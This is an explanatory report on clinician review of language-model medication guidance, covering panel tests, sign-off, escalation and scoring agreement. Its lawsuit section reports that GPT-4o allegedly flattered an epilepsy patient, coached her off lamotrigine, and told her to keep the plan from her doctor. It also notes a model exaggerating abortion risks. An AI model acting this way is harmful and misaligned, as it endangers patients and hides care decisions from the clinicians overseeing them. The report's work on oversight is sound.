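# Clinician review of language-model medication guidance before patients receive it

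## What medication guidance from a language model is, and where a clinician can check it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that generates answers to questions asked in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most familiar product that uses one. Medication guidance here means any LLM output about a patient's medicines, from an explanation of a pharmacy label to a recommendation about what dose to take or whether to stop or renew a drug. Some of this guidance passes through a hospital or clinic, where a physician, pharmacist or nurse can check it before the patient acts on it, but much of it goes straight to the patient's phone.

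Checking matters largely because of how developers train these models. An LLM learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and its developers then tune it towards answers that people rate highly. Both steps reward text that reads like a good answer. "Take one tablet a day" and "take one tablet a week" are equally good English, but for some drugs taking the weekly dose every day can be fatal, so fluency is almost no evidence that an instruction is right. Newer systems can search drug references or read parts of a patient's record before they answer. That removes some mistakes, but the model still has to pick out the relevant fact and apply it to the person asking.

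### What patients ask for, and what goes wrong

The risk from a wrong answer depends on what the patient asks. Explaining a label carries the least risk, since a prescriber has already chosen the drug and dose, and the patient can check the answer against the bottle. Questions about side effects and interactions (one drug changing the effect of another) are riskier, because false reassurance can keep someone on a drug that is harming them. Advice on a missed dose also needs care because it depends heavily on the drug. With many medicines, the patient takes the missed tablet on remembering it, unless the next one is nearly due. But someone who has gone a week or so without lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, generally has to build up again from a low dose, because returning straight to the full dose raises the risk of a severe rash.

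A recommendation to change a dose or stop a drug goes further, since it overrides a decision that a prescriber made knowing the patient's history. Renewing a prescription comes last because the output is an action rather than advice. One more supply of a blood-pressure tablet that someone has taken for years is often safer than a dose change, but the pharmacy dispenses it and the patient may have no explanation to read and question. The public seems to regard refills as fairly minor. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,737 US adults in June whether a provider should tell them about particular uses of AI, 64% said yes for ordering refills and 81% for making a diagnosis. However, the question did not distinguish between ordering a refill that a doctor has already authorised and deciding to renew a prescription, which is a bigger step.

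Errors come in four main kinds, and each asks something different of the person checking.

| Kind of error | Example | What a reviewer needs in order to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Methotrexate every day for rheumatoid arthritis, where the usual schedule is once a week | A drug reference, and the reason for the prescription |
| Missed interaction or contraindication (a condition that rules a drug out) | Ibuprofen for back pain in a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin; the pair can cause serious bleeding | The full list of medicines and conditions |
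| Omitted warning | Correct instructions for long-term prednisone, with no mention that stopping suddenly is dangerous | A prior idea of what a complete answer contains |
| Right in general, wrong for this patient | The standard dose of gabapentin for someone whose failing kidneys clear the drug slowly | The patient's record, here a recent kidney test |

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. A reviewer who doubts a statement can check it in a drug reference in a minute. An omission gives the reviewer no statement to check, so to notice that the prednisone answer lacks its warning, they have to recall what a complete answer would contain and compare the two. They have to do this for every answer, including the many that are complete. A well-organised answer makes this harder because it looks finished. Some omissions, such as a missing sentence about pregnancy, are harmless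 to most patients and dangerous to a few, and a reviewer without the patient's record cannot tell which group the patient is in.

Mistakes also differ in severity. A harmful error is a wrong statement or an omission that could injure a patient who follows the guidance. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* (Aydin, Karabacak and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Iqbal and colleagues in which dermatologists approved 98.87% of ChatGPT's medication suggestions. The dermatologists still found wrong classification codes, which patients would not notice, and wrong routes of administration, which could harm a patient who swallows a medicine meant for the skin.

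In the early tests that Aydin and colleagues collected, language models did worst when the answer depended on the particular patient. In one, ChatGPT got only 16.7% of dose adjustments right for patients with poor kidney function. In another, ChatGPT-3.5 was asked which medicines older patients on many drugs could stop, and it often chose painkillers without considering the patients' pain. Sheikh and colleagues compared answers about over-the-counter medicines and supplements in kidney disease with Micromedex, a professional drug reference. ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with it 64.5% of the time and ChatGPT-4 81.4%. Some errors were too cautious. ChatGPT-3.5 exaggerated the risks of self-managed medication abortion, and an answer like that can harm patients by scaring them away from treatment. OpenAI has long since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date, but Aydin and colleagues'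 explanation is less dated. They suggest that a system without the patient's history, test results and medicine list falls back on general advice.

### Where the clinician stands

Panel review takes place before anyone uses the system for care. Clinicians score a set of its answers, and if the answers are bad enough, the system never reaches patients. A panel is good at finding recurring errors, such as failing to ask about kidney disease. But it can judge only how the version it tested answered the questions it chose, and it cannot stop a wrong answer that the system gives a patient three months later. Developers can bring the test closer to practice with silent mode, in which the system runs on real cases and staff record its output, but nobody uses that output for care.

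Under sign-off, a clinician reads each answer, edits it if needed and approves it before the patient receives it. This gives the clinician a chance to catch each mistake before it reaches the patient, including mistakes that no panel thought to look for. The protection depends on how carefully the clinician reads, and reviewing clinicians do miss harmful errors. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Sign-off also takes clinician time for every message, so organisations look for ways to do less of it.

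In retrospective review, clinicians check all cases, or only a sample, after the answer or decision has taken effect. This cannot prevent the first exposure to a mistake, but it can shorten the exposure. If a pharmacist finds a mistaken 90-day renewal on the second day, the patient has taken the wrong tablets for only two days. Even that is too late for a drug that causes harm within hours. Reviewing only a sample also leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected, although it lets the organisation estimate how many there are.

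The remaining option is escalation, in which the system chooses some cases to pass to a clinician instead of answering or deciding them itself. Telling the user to see a doctor is not escalation, because no clinician receives the case. Escalation works when the system recognises that a case is difficult, but a model that mistakes a dangerous request for a routine one will answer it. Escalation based on the model's own judgement therefore tends to fail in the cases that most need a clinician. Fixed rules help because they don't depend on the model's assessment of the particular patient. For example, a rule can send every request to stop an anti-seizure drug to a neurologist, though the software still has to recognise the request when the patient words it oddly.

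Organisations can combine these checks in a staged rollout. Each new stage includes a wider group or less review, and depends on the results of the previous one. Healthcare workers often get access before patients, who tend to get worse results than testers do.

Two measures describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of harmful errors that the reviewer corrects or blocks (statisticians call it the reviewer's sensitivity). The residual error rate is the share of all answers that still contain a harmful error after review. Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them with a harmful error, and reviewers stop 40 of the 50. The catch rate is 40/50, or 80%, and the residual error rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. As long as the reviewers introduce no errors of their own,

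residual error rate = error rate before review × (1 − catch rate).

A better system that made only 5 harmful errors per 1,000 answers would leave harmful errors in 0.5% of the answers patients receive, even if the reviewer caught none of them. So the catch rate alone does not show how safe patients are. Judging that also requires the system's error rate and some idea of how serious the missed errors are.

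How well the guidance is checked also depends on who reads it. Physicians know why the patient takes the drug, what happened with the alternatives and what is likely to happen if the patient stops, and they have the authority to change the plan. Pharmacists train in dose ranges, drug interactions and dose adjustments for kidney function. They may also have a list that combines prescriptions from several doctors, although it can miss whatever the patient buys elsewhere. Nurses often know how treatment is going at home, including whether the patient can swallow the tablets or has been skipping them, and in many clinics they read patients' messages first. One profession's knowledge doesn't substitute very well for another's. A pharmacist who sees only a medicine list may approve a correct dose of a drug the patient should no longer be taking, and a physician working outside their specialty may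 approve a dose that a pharmacist would have questioned.

### Guidance that no clinician reviews

Many people already ask general chatbots health questions and get answers without any of these checks. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason and 22% for information about treatments. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a March poll, found that 32% had used them for health information in the past year.

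Figures on medication questions are rougher. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information, and 46% of those who had done so in the past 30 days had asked about medication side effects. Those figures imply about 12% of adults, but the data table from West Health-Gallup, the partnership behind the survey, gives 18% of respondents. The most likely explanation is that more people remember asking when a questionnaire lists the topics one by one. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) reports that 26% asked about side effects or dosage, but the publisher that ran the poll has its own AI search tool.

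People also act on the answers. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. PBS's *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes a Texas woman who asks ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by SingleCare, a prescription-discount company, 49% of AI users said the guidance had changed how they took a medicine, though a vendor's survey calls for some caution. Raynes and Maese also found that 11% of recent users had received advice they believed was unsafe. That figure is a poor measure of how often the advice was unsafe, because patients who cannot recognise a wrong dose will not report it.

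OpenAI's counts cover health questions of every kind. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) cites a company figure of more than 230 million a week for health and wellness. Since July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), eligible US users have been able to connect their medical records. This supplies some of the missing patient history but does not add a clinician. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the service as a support for care that is not meant to diagnose or treat. A user who edits the medicine list there changes only ChatGPT's copy, not the doctor's record.

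Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern unreviewed drug advice. In one, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, allege that ChatGPT advised him to take the sedative Xanax for nausea from kratom, a supplement, without warning him of the risk, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*.

The other case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, who died in February 2026. Rosenbluth's *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* tells her story, and Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* relays details from chat logs that The New York Times examined. In January, Wan feared that lamotrigine was slowing her speech and thinking, and she asked about cutting her dose from 400 to 300 milligrams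 a day. The chatbot called this "reasonable" and then wrote schedules for further cuts. She raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. The chatbot sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional, but in many chats, including some about alarming symptoms, it did not. When she asked near the end whether to start taking the drug again, it answered, "Maintain 0 mg tomorrow."

Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they also allege that the model, GPT-4o, designed a schedule for reducing her medication to zero over roughly 25 days, told her not to mention it at a medical appointment, and praised her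 for refusing a blood test that could have revealed her falling drug levels. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued GPT-4o, which critics had faulted for agreeing too readily with users.

IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT's advice caused her death. Her parents say the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis made when doctors find no other cause, and that her blood contained little lamotrigine. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of such a death, but people who take their medicine as prescribed also die this way.

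Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that he would not have considered lowering the drug for a patient like her. If he had reviewed the answers before she saw them, he would presumably have blocked the first schedule. If the allegation about concealment is true, her doctors had little chance of discovering the plan at her ordinary appointments.

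## Testing answers with a panel of clinicians before any use

If a panel test gives a bad result, the developer loses time but nobody is injured. The test's usefulness depends largely on choices the organisation makes before the clinicians start scoring.

The organisation begins by writing down the intended use, narrowly enough that a reviewer can tell when an answer falls outside it. "Helps patients with their medicines" is too vague to test. "Explains the label of a prescription that a doctor has already written, for adults, for 120 listed drugs" is much better. The list lets the organisation leave out medicines such as lithium, where the gap between a useful dose and a poisonous one is small. Reviewers can also check answers against it, which matters because models do stray from their task. *The quality and safety of using generative AI to produce patient-centred discharge instructions*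 tested GPT-3.5 on turning 100 hospital discharge summaries into instructions for patients, and found potentially harmful safety problems in 18% of the results. It also found that 3% included new medications, which a tool for explaining existing prescriptions should never add.

The plan should also fix the model version, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the prompt) and any drug reference it can search. If any of these changes during testing, the scores will combine results from different systems instead of measuring the one patients will use.

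### Building the cases

The test questions should come from real messages and records, with the names removed, because clinicians who invent questions tend to include the relevant facts and raise one problem at a time. A random sample of real questions can still contain too few of the cases that matter most. If one question in 100 concerns pregnancy, 300 random cases will contain about three. So the team adds cases where mistakes are more likely or more harmful: high-risk drugs such as insulin and blood thinners, kidney disease, pregnancy, children (whose doses often depend on weight) and patients who take many medicines.

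Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a system that read the records of general-practice patients in England, looked for medication safety problems and proposed what to do about them. They chose 300 patients from a database of 2,125,549 adults. One hundred had records that matched a known prescribing hazard, such as a beta-blocker in someone with asthma. Another hundred matched no hazard but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with the practice. The last hundred also matched no hazard, and the system had flagged half of them as needing action. The researchers dropped 23 patients, mostly for poor data, leaving 277. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system's average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more, so a test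 made up of simple cases would have overstated its performance.

Adding difficult cases to the test means the raw error rate no longer predicts what patients would encounter. Suppose people with kidney disease make up 30% of the test but only 5% of expected users, and the system makes a harmful error in 10% of their answers and 1% of everyone else's. The raw rate is 3.7%, but the rate weighted to the expected users is about 1.5%. The team should report the weighted rate and the rate for each group, since a kidney patient's risk is still 10%.

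Each case should also go through the system several times, because an LLM can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times on each patient's record. When the system's first answer was that a patient needed no action, about 37% of the reruns answered that action was needed. A panel that sees only one answer per question can easily pass a system that happened to be right on that run.

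### Scoring each answer

Reviewers should not know who or what wrote each answer. Pharmacists can answer some of the same questions, and the people running the test can then put all the answers into one format and shuffle them. This also gives the panel a fair comparison, since pharmacists make mistakes too. An experienced reviewer may still guess which answers came from an LLM, because they are often longer and tidier than a busy pharmacist's.

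At least two clinicians score each answer independently. Before reading it, each clinician lists the points a safe answer must contain, which makes omissions much easier to spot. They then score correctness, omissions and the severity of possible harm separately, because clear writing can compensate for a missing warning in a single overall mark.

Normand and colleagues tried using records of what doctors did as the right answers, which would have been cheaper than using a panel. They had to give this up because the codes staff assigned to medication reviews gave almost no information about which patients had needed a change. In the three months after reviews coded as finding a problem, 30.8% of medicines changed, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none.

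### Grading harm that has not happened

Hospitals commonly rate the severity of medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, a US body (NCC MERP, 2022). The index's nine categories run from A, for circumstances that could lead to an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a death. The categories in between depend on whether the error reached the patient and how much harm followed.

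Taken literally, the index would give every mistake the panel found the same grade, because an error that does not reach the patient belongs in category B however dangerous it is. Reviewers therefore have to grade what could happen if a patient followed the answer and nobody stepped in, rather than what did happen. A University of Southern California manual for pharmacists, USC (2012), makes a similar change, slightly rewording the categories so that they also cover harm that a pharmacist prevented. Normand and colleagues also adapted a World Health Organization scale, grading the likely outcome if someone carried out the system's advice without further review.

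An adapted version of the index might look like this:

| Category | What the index records after an error | What the panel asks before release |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | The error reached the patient without harm, though D needed monitoring or treatment to make sure of that | Would a patient who followed this answer come to no harm, or need an extra check at most? |
| E and F | Temporary harm, with a hospital stay in F | Could it cause harm from which the patient would recover? |
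| G and H | Permanent harm, or an emergency that needed life support | Could it cause lasting injury or a life-threatening emergency? |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death | Could it contribute to a death? |

Merging categories loses some detail, but that detail is not worth much if reviewers cannot apply the distinctions consistently. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) notes that users could read some of the nine categories as substantially similar.

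"Could" also needs a definition. If patients on warfarin read in an answer that ibuprofen is fine for a sore back, most who take a few tablets will be unharmed, but a small number will have a serious bleed. Two pharmacists who agree entirely about the pharmacology may still grade that answer differently, with one choosing C for the most likely outcome and the other choosing I for the worst plausible outcome. The simplest remedy is to score severity and likelihood separately and to give reviewers several graded examples before they start.

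### What 92% agreement can hide

Suppose two pharmacists each judge the same 200 answers as harmful or not.

| | Second pharmacist: harmful | Second pharmacist: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **First pharmacist: harmful** | 8 | 8 |
| **First pharmacist: not harmful** | 8 | 176 |

The two pharmacists agree on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%, but they would have agreed on just as many if the second had approved every answer without reading it, because the first objects to only 16. When harmful answers are rare, two reviewers will agree most of the time almost regardless of how well they read.

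Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two raters reached with the agreement they would reach by chance if each handed out the same number of "harmful" verdicts at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here each pharmacist calls 16 of 200 answers (8%) harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" for 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the answers and both say "not harmful" for 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464, so chance agreement is 0.8528. Their observed agreement is 0.92, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the pharmacist who approved everything would score. These two pharmacists achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

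Kappa depends on how common harmful answers are. If the pharmacists still disagreed on 16 answers, but both called 92 harmful and both passed 92, raw agreement would again be 92% and kappa would be 0.84. So a low kappa does not prove that the reviewers were careless, and kappas from two different test sets are hard to compare. It is best to publish the four counts alongside kappa and any headline agreement rate, including the rates from Utah's prescription-renewal pilot.

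Whether the system passes the test and can be released depends on how the organisation treats the pharmacists' disagreement. Both pharmacists object to 4% of the answers, and at least one objects to 12%. With a limit of 5%, the system would pass on the first count and fail on the second. If a third clinician reviewed the 16 disputed answers and upheld the objections to three of them, the system would fail.

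Both pharmacists may also have missed some of the same harmful answers. If every objection was correct, each pharmacist caught only half of what the other caught. If their misses were also independent, they both missed about 8 more harmful answers, for a total of 32, or 16%. However, some objections will be false alarms, which lowers the estimate, and two pharmacists with the same training tend to miss the same things, which raises it.

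Clinicians reviewing the same text can disagree about what is wrong with it. *Beyond GPT-4* (Nelson and Wright, 2026) discusses a study by Jones and colleagues in which GPT-4 rewrote 20 NHS guidelines on injectable medicines to make them easier to read, and three pharmacists checked the results. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of 153 subsections, but all three found one in only 8. A single reviewer flagged 65% of all the issues. These guidelines were for staff, but omitting a precaution is the same kind of error in a patient's instructions, and one reviewer working alone would have missed many of the omissions.

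An older study shows the same thing with higher stakes. Chase, Most and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, tested four models in autumn 2023 on seven invented intensive-care cases. Seven critical-care pharmacists, who did not know which model had written which regimen, judged whether each regimen contained a potentially life-threatening recommendation. They said it did in 16.3% of judgements for GPT-4, 28.6% for Llama-2-70b, 38.8% for GPT-3.5 and 57.1% for Claude-2. The abstract presents these figures as shares of the regimens, but they are shares of the 49 verdicts per model, from seven pharmacists on seven cases. All seven GPT-3.5 regimens were flagged by at least one pharmacist, but only 19 of the 49 verdicts were positive. Chase and colleagues let each pharmacist decide what counted as "life-threatening", which probably explains some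 of the disagreement.

Some of the errors were less debatable. One model recommended 250 mL of very concentrated (23.4%) saline for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, when the usual dose is 30 mL. All four models are now obsolete and the percentages are only of historical interest, but it is still difficult to get experts to agree on what is dangerous.

To settle a disagreement, a third clinician can read both reviewers' reasons without knowing whose they are. Many disagreements are about facts and can be resolved with a drug reference. Others arise because the scoring rules were unclear, in which case the team should rewrite the rules and score those answers again. In either case, the team should keep the original scores, because a later consensus hides how uncertain the panel was. Averaging the scores is worse, because it can produce a rating that neither reviewer would give,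 such as "moderate" when one pharmacist calls an answer harmless and the other calls it potentially fatal.

### What result should block release

The organisation should write its release rule before it sees any scores, because afterwards people can easily find reasons to dismiss a failure as unrepresentative. The rule might block release after any confirmed error that could cause death or lasting injury, and limit less serious harmful errors both overall and within each high-risk group. If the system fails, the developer can fix it, but the next test needs new cases because the developer has seen the old ones. A clean result on a few hundred answers cannot rule out rare errors, which take far larger samples to find.

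The rule should rest on counts of harmful errors, because average quality scores can look good even when harmful errors occur. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that adds plain-language instructions to electronic prescriptions in Brazil's public health system. Sixty-two physicians, nurses and dentists wrote prescriptions for 16 simulated patients. Software then generated instructions with ChatGPT-4.0, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1-8B, or the same Llama model after it had retrieved text from official patient leaflets. The prescribers rated the instructions without knowing which model had written them, giving 198 ratings in total, 66 per model.

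| | ChatGPT-4.0 | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-8B with leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median overall score, out of 100 | 88.4 | 66.5 | 79.9 |
| Could lead to incorrect use of the medicine | 15 (23%) | 19 (29%) | 19 (29%) |
| Contradictory or vague | 4 (6%) | 23 (35%) | 11 (17%) |
| Factual error of a non-medical kind | 1 (2%) | 10 (15%) | 5 (8%) |
| Unrelated to the prescription, or nonsensical | 7 (11%) | 9 (14%) | 6 (9%) |

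(The paper gives 22.8% for incorrect use with both Llama versions, but 19 of 66 is 28.8%.)

ChatGPT-4.0's instructions received a median score of 88.4, but raters thought nearly a quarter of them could lead a patient to take the medicine incorrectly. Adding the leaflets roughly halved the vague instructions and the factual errors, but did not change the number that could lead to incorrect use. Reis and colleagues concluded that the scores justify a pilot in which the prescriber can accept, edit or delete each text. That seems defensible as long as prescribers read the texts, but the same results would be a poor basis for sending instructions straight to patients.

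The error counts are somewhat unreliable. The four error types do not grade severity, so taking a tablet at the wrong time of day would count the same as taking ten times the dose. It also appears that the software wrote a new text for each prescription and that only the prescriber rated it, so no second reviewer could confirm or dismiss an error. The spread of scores within a single scenario ranged from 4.2% to 85.8% of the average, but this combines differences between the raters with differences between the texts they read.

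### Finding a problem and choosing the right action

A release rule also has to specify which task the system must get right. Normand and colleagues' results differed greatly between noticing a problem and choosing what to do about it. They tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, without access to any drug reference. An experienced clinician judged that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action, and the system had flagged all 206. It had also correctly flagged no problem in 59 of the 71 patients who needed nothing.

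Of the 206 patients who needed something done, the model correctly identified every problem in only 121. It also proposed the right action for 71 of those, or about a third of the 206. Including the 59 patients it correctly left alone, 130 of its 277 outputs (46.9%) were fully correct.

One of the 45 failures the paper describes in detail involved a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity who was taking a combined contraceptive pill. The system recognised that the pill might be less effective at her weight, but it recommended stopping it and then discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime. Reviewers who scored only whether the system had spotted the problem would have given it full marks.

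Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Of these, 25 came from wrong facts, such as misstating what a tablet contains. In the other 153, the system misjudged the patient, the order of steps, how the NHS works in practice or how much it could safely conclude from the record. A clinician judged that if the advice had been followed without review, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm. The system advised immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, for a patient with heart failure, without considering that the drug might be controlling her heart rate. The researchers warn that these figures may partly reflect the task, since changes to long-term medicines carry fewer chances for serious harm than emergency prescribing does.

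The perfect detection rate probably overstates the system's performance. A single clinician read each record with the system's output on the screen, and reviewers tend to anchor on a suggestion they have already seen. Normand and colleagues estimated this effect from the system's consistency across repeated runs. They calculated that the system should match the clinician's verdicts on whether a patient needed action about 87.8% of the time, but the run the clinician had seen matched 95.7% of the time. The two figures should have been roughly equal if the clinician had judged the records independently. The method is crude, but the result clearly suggests anchoring, which is a good reason to have reviewers write down their own view before they see the output.

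The paper also compares gpt-oss-120b with smaller models, including Google's MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training. On an automated scale, MedGemma scored 0.239 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459. The comparison probably favours gpt-oss-120b, because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on that model's output. Newer models may do better than any of these, but they would have to be tested to find out.

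### A company's test with 6,234 clinicians

Hippocratic AI, a US company that sells automated phone agents to healthcare organisations, has run a far larger programme than any of these. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025), the company's own account by its chief medical officer, reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated 307,038 calls with an agent. The agent handles patient education, follow-up and administrative tasks but does not diagnose. When someone flagged a possible error, the company's nurses reviewed it first and passed it to a physician if necessary.

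According to Bhimani, the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% before the company's Polaris models to 96.79% with Polaris 1.0, 98.75% with 2.0 and 99.38% with 3.0. Across the three versions, advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then 0.07%. Advice that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%. The company describes this last change as eliminating severe harm, and says the programme supports running over 95% of patient calls without a human on the line.

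The large number of calls helps, because a test of a few hundred cases would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 calls. But "0.00%" is a rounded figure. If 100,000 of the calls had used Polaris 3.0, four severe errors would still round to 0.00%. To check the result, an outsider would need to know how many calls each version handled and how many concerned medicines. They would also need to know who played the patients, how the company chose the scenarios, whether a second clinician listened to unflagged calls, and whether the final scores came from calls that developers had not already used to improve the system. A random sample of recordings, including unflagged ones, would be most useful if independent clinicians could score it without seeing the company's verdicts. Until someone does this, the figures show that the company's own process found fewer errors in each new version,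 which is encouraging but weaker evidence than an independent test.

### What a panel cannot test

Even a well-run panel works with questions that somebody has selected and tidied. Where a test question might be whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, a real patient may ask whether "the red ones" are all right with "my thinner", or mention the ibuprofen only in a third message about something else. Sampling real messages helps, but a fixed set of questions can't include the follow-up question a patient will ask after a confusing answer.

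Missing records are harder still. One of Normand and colleagues' patients was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes whose general-practice record listed no insulin. The system recommended starting insulin urgently. The clinician realised that she must already be getting it from a hospital, because people with type 1 diabetes cannot live without it. The clinician could infer this only because of the diagnosis. If a hospital clinic had been supplying a blood thinner that wasn't in the record, the clinician would have missed it too, since both the clinician and the system were reading the same data. A trial in silent mode uses live records with the same kinds of gaps, but it exposes a gap only if someone checks with the patient or the hospital.

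Panel reviewers also work in unusually good conditions. Reis and colleagues' prescribers were volunteers who rated about three texts each, knew they were looking for errors, and reported a median confidence of 100 out of 100 in their ability to judge the case. A nurse approving drafts between appointments has dozens to get through, most of them fine, while a patient waits. A panel can estimate how often the system is wrong, but researchers have to test nurses under those working conditions to find out how often they would notice the errors.

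## Approving each answer before the patient sees it

The protection sign-off gives depends partly on seemingly minor details, such as whether the clinician can see a recent kidney test without opening another window and whether rejecting a draft takes longer than approving it.

### From the patient's question to the reply

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril and a water tablet for high blood pressure messages her clinic through its secure patient portal to ask what she can take for a sore knee. The model receives her message and a summary of her record, then drafts a reply saying that ibuprofen with food is fine for a few days. Taking ibuprofen with those two drugs can injure the kidneys, so the clinician should stop this draft.

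Whether clinicians catch an error in a draft answer depends heavily on what the screen shows beside it. If it shows only the patient's message, nothing on the screen contradicts the advice. If it shows the summary that the model received, the clinician can catch a mistake in the model's reasoning but not a drug that the summary left out. Showing the full medicine list, allergies and recent test results is safer. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a review page of this kind for reports to patients with long-term conditions. Each passage of the draft sits next to the chart it describes, the physician ticks a box to confirm the medicines, and the draft must state when data are missing rather than fill the gap with a guess.

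The clinician can then approve the draft, edit it, discard it and write a new reply, or call the patient. A call is sometimes the only good option. If the woman with the sore knee has already been taking ibuprofen for two weeks, she may need a blood test, and the clinician can't find that out by editing the draft. But a tired clinician has a reason to approve the draft instead, because approving takes one click and a call takes ten minutes.

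The system should log the original draft, the text the patient received, the model version, the information the model had, who approved the reply and how long they had it open. Without the original draft, nobody can tell later what the reviewer changed. Even a full log can't prove that the clinician read and agreed with a draft they approved without edits.

The clinician who approves the reply normally takes responsibility for it, even though they did not write it and somebody else may have set the pace of review. Zhang and colleagues cite a legal review which holds that physicians keep full liability when they use AI tools, and an insurance article which warns that malpractice policies often exclude incidents involving AI.

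### A draft in the patient portal

In the simplest form of sign-off, a language model drafts a reply and a clinician edits it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Dartmouth College, examines how much of such drafts clinicians would keep. The team extracted 146,000 conversations, each made up of a patient's message and a clinician's written reply, from 610,000 portal messages from a large US academic hospital.

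Dartmouth's July announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than writing replies themselves. That is plausible, but the researchers did not time anyone, and the announcement lists measuring actual editing time as future work. About 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations were used as training data, and the three test sets contained only 300, 100 and 300 messages.

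Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing a draft would need. They had a language model compare the draft with a reply written by a clinician and count what the clinician would need to add and delete. The model, a specially trained version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, agreed with expert human annotators 96% of the time.

One test used 300 real messages, which paid clinicians answered without the usual time pressure. Three small models (Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B) then drafted replies with minimal guidance. On average, only 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician wrote. Training the models on the 144,000 older conversations raised the matching share to 15% but lowered the coverage to 16%, so the clinician would have had less to delete but more to add.

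These numbers probably exaggerate how much editing would happen in a clinic. The method counts a sentence as deleted whenever the clinician would not have written it, but a busy nurse would leave in a harmless sentence about drinking enough water. Clinicians also differ, so a colleague's reply would need editing too. The models were also small. The researchers did test Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS (which the announcement calls ChatGPT), but only on the set of 100 partly synthetic messages.

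The models were also poor at asking patients questions, and this finding matters more for safety. Dartmouth's announcement describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine, while the physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could find no false statements in that draft and still send the wrong reply.

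### A plan that the physician authorises later

Google has tried a design in which the model mostly asks questions and leaves the advice to a physician. The company's research system for medical conversations is the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE). It takes the patient's history by text chat but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend any treatment, medicine or test for that patient. Another component checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites it, up to three times, if it contains such advice.

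After the chat, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, along with a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this hours later because the patient receives no advice before the review.

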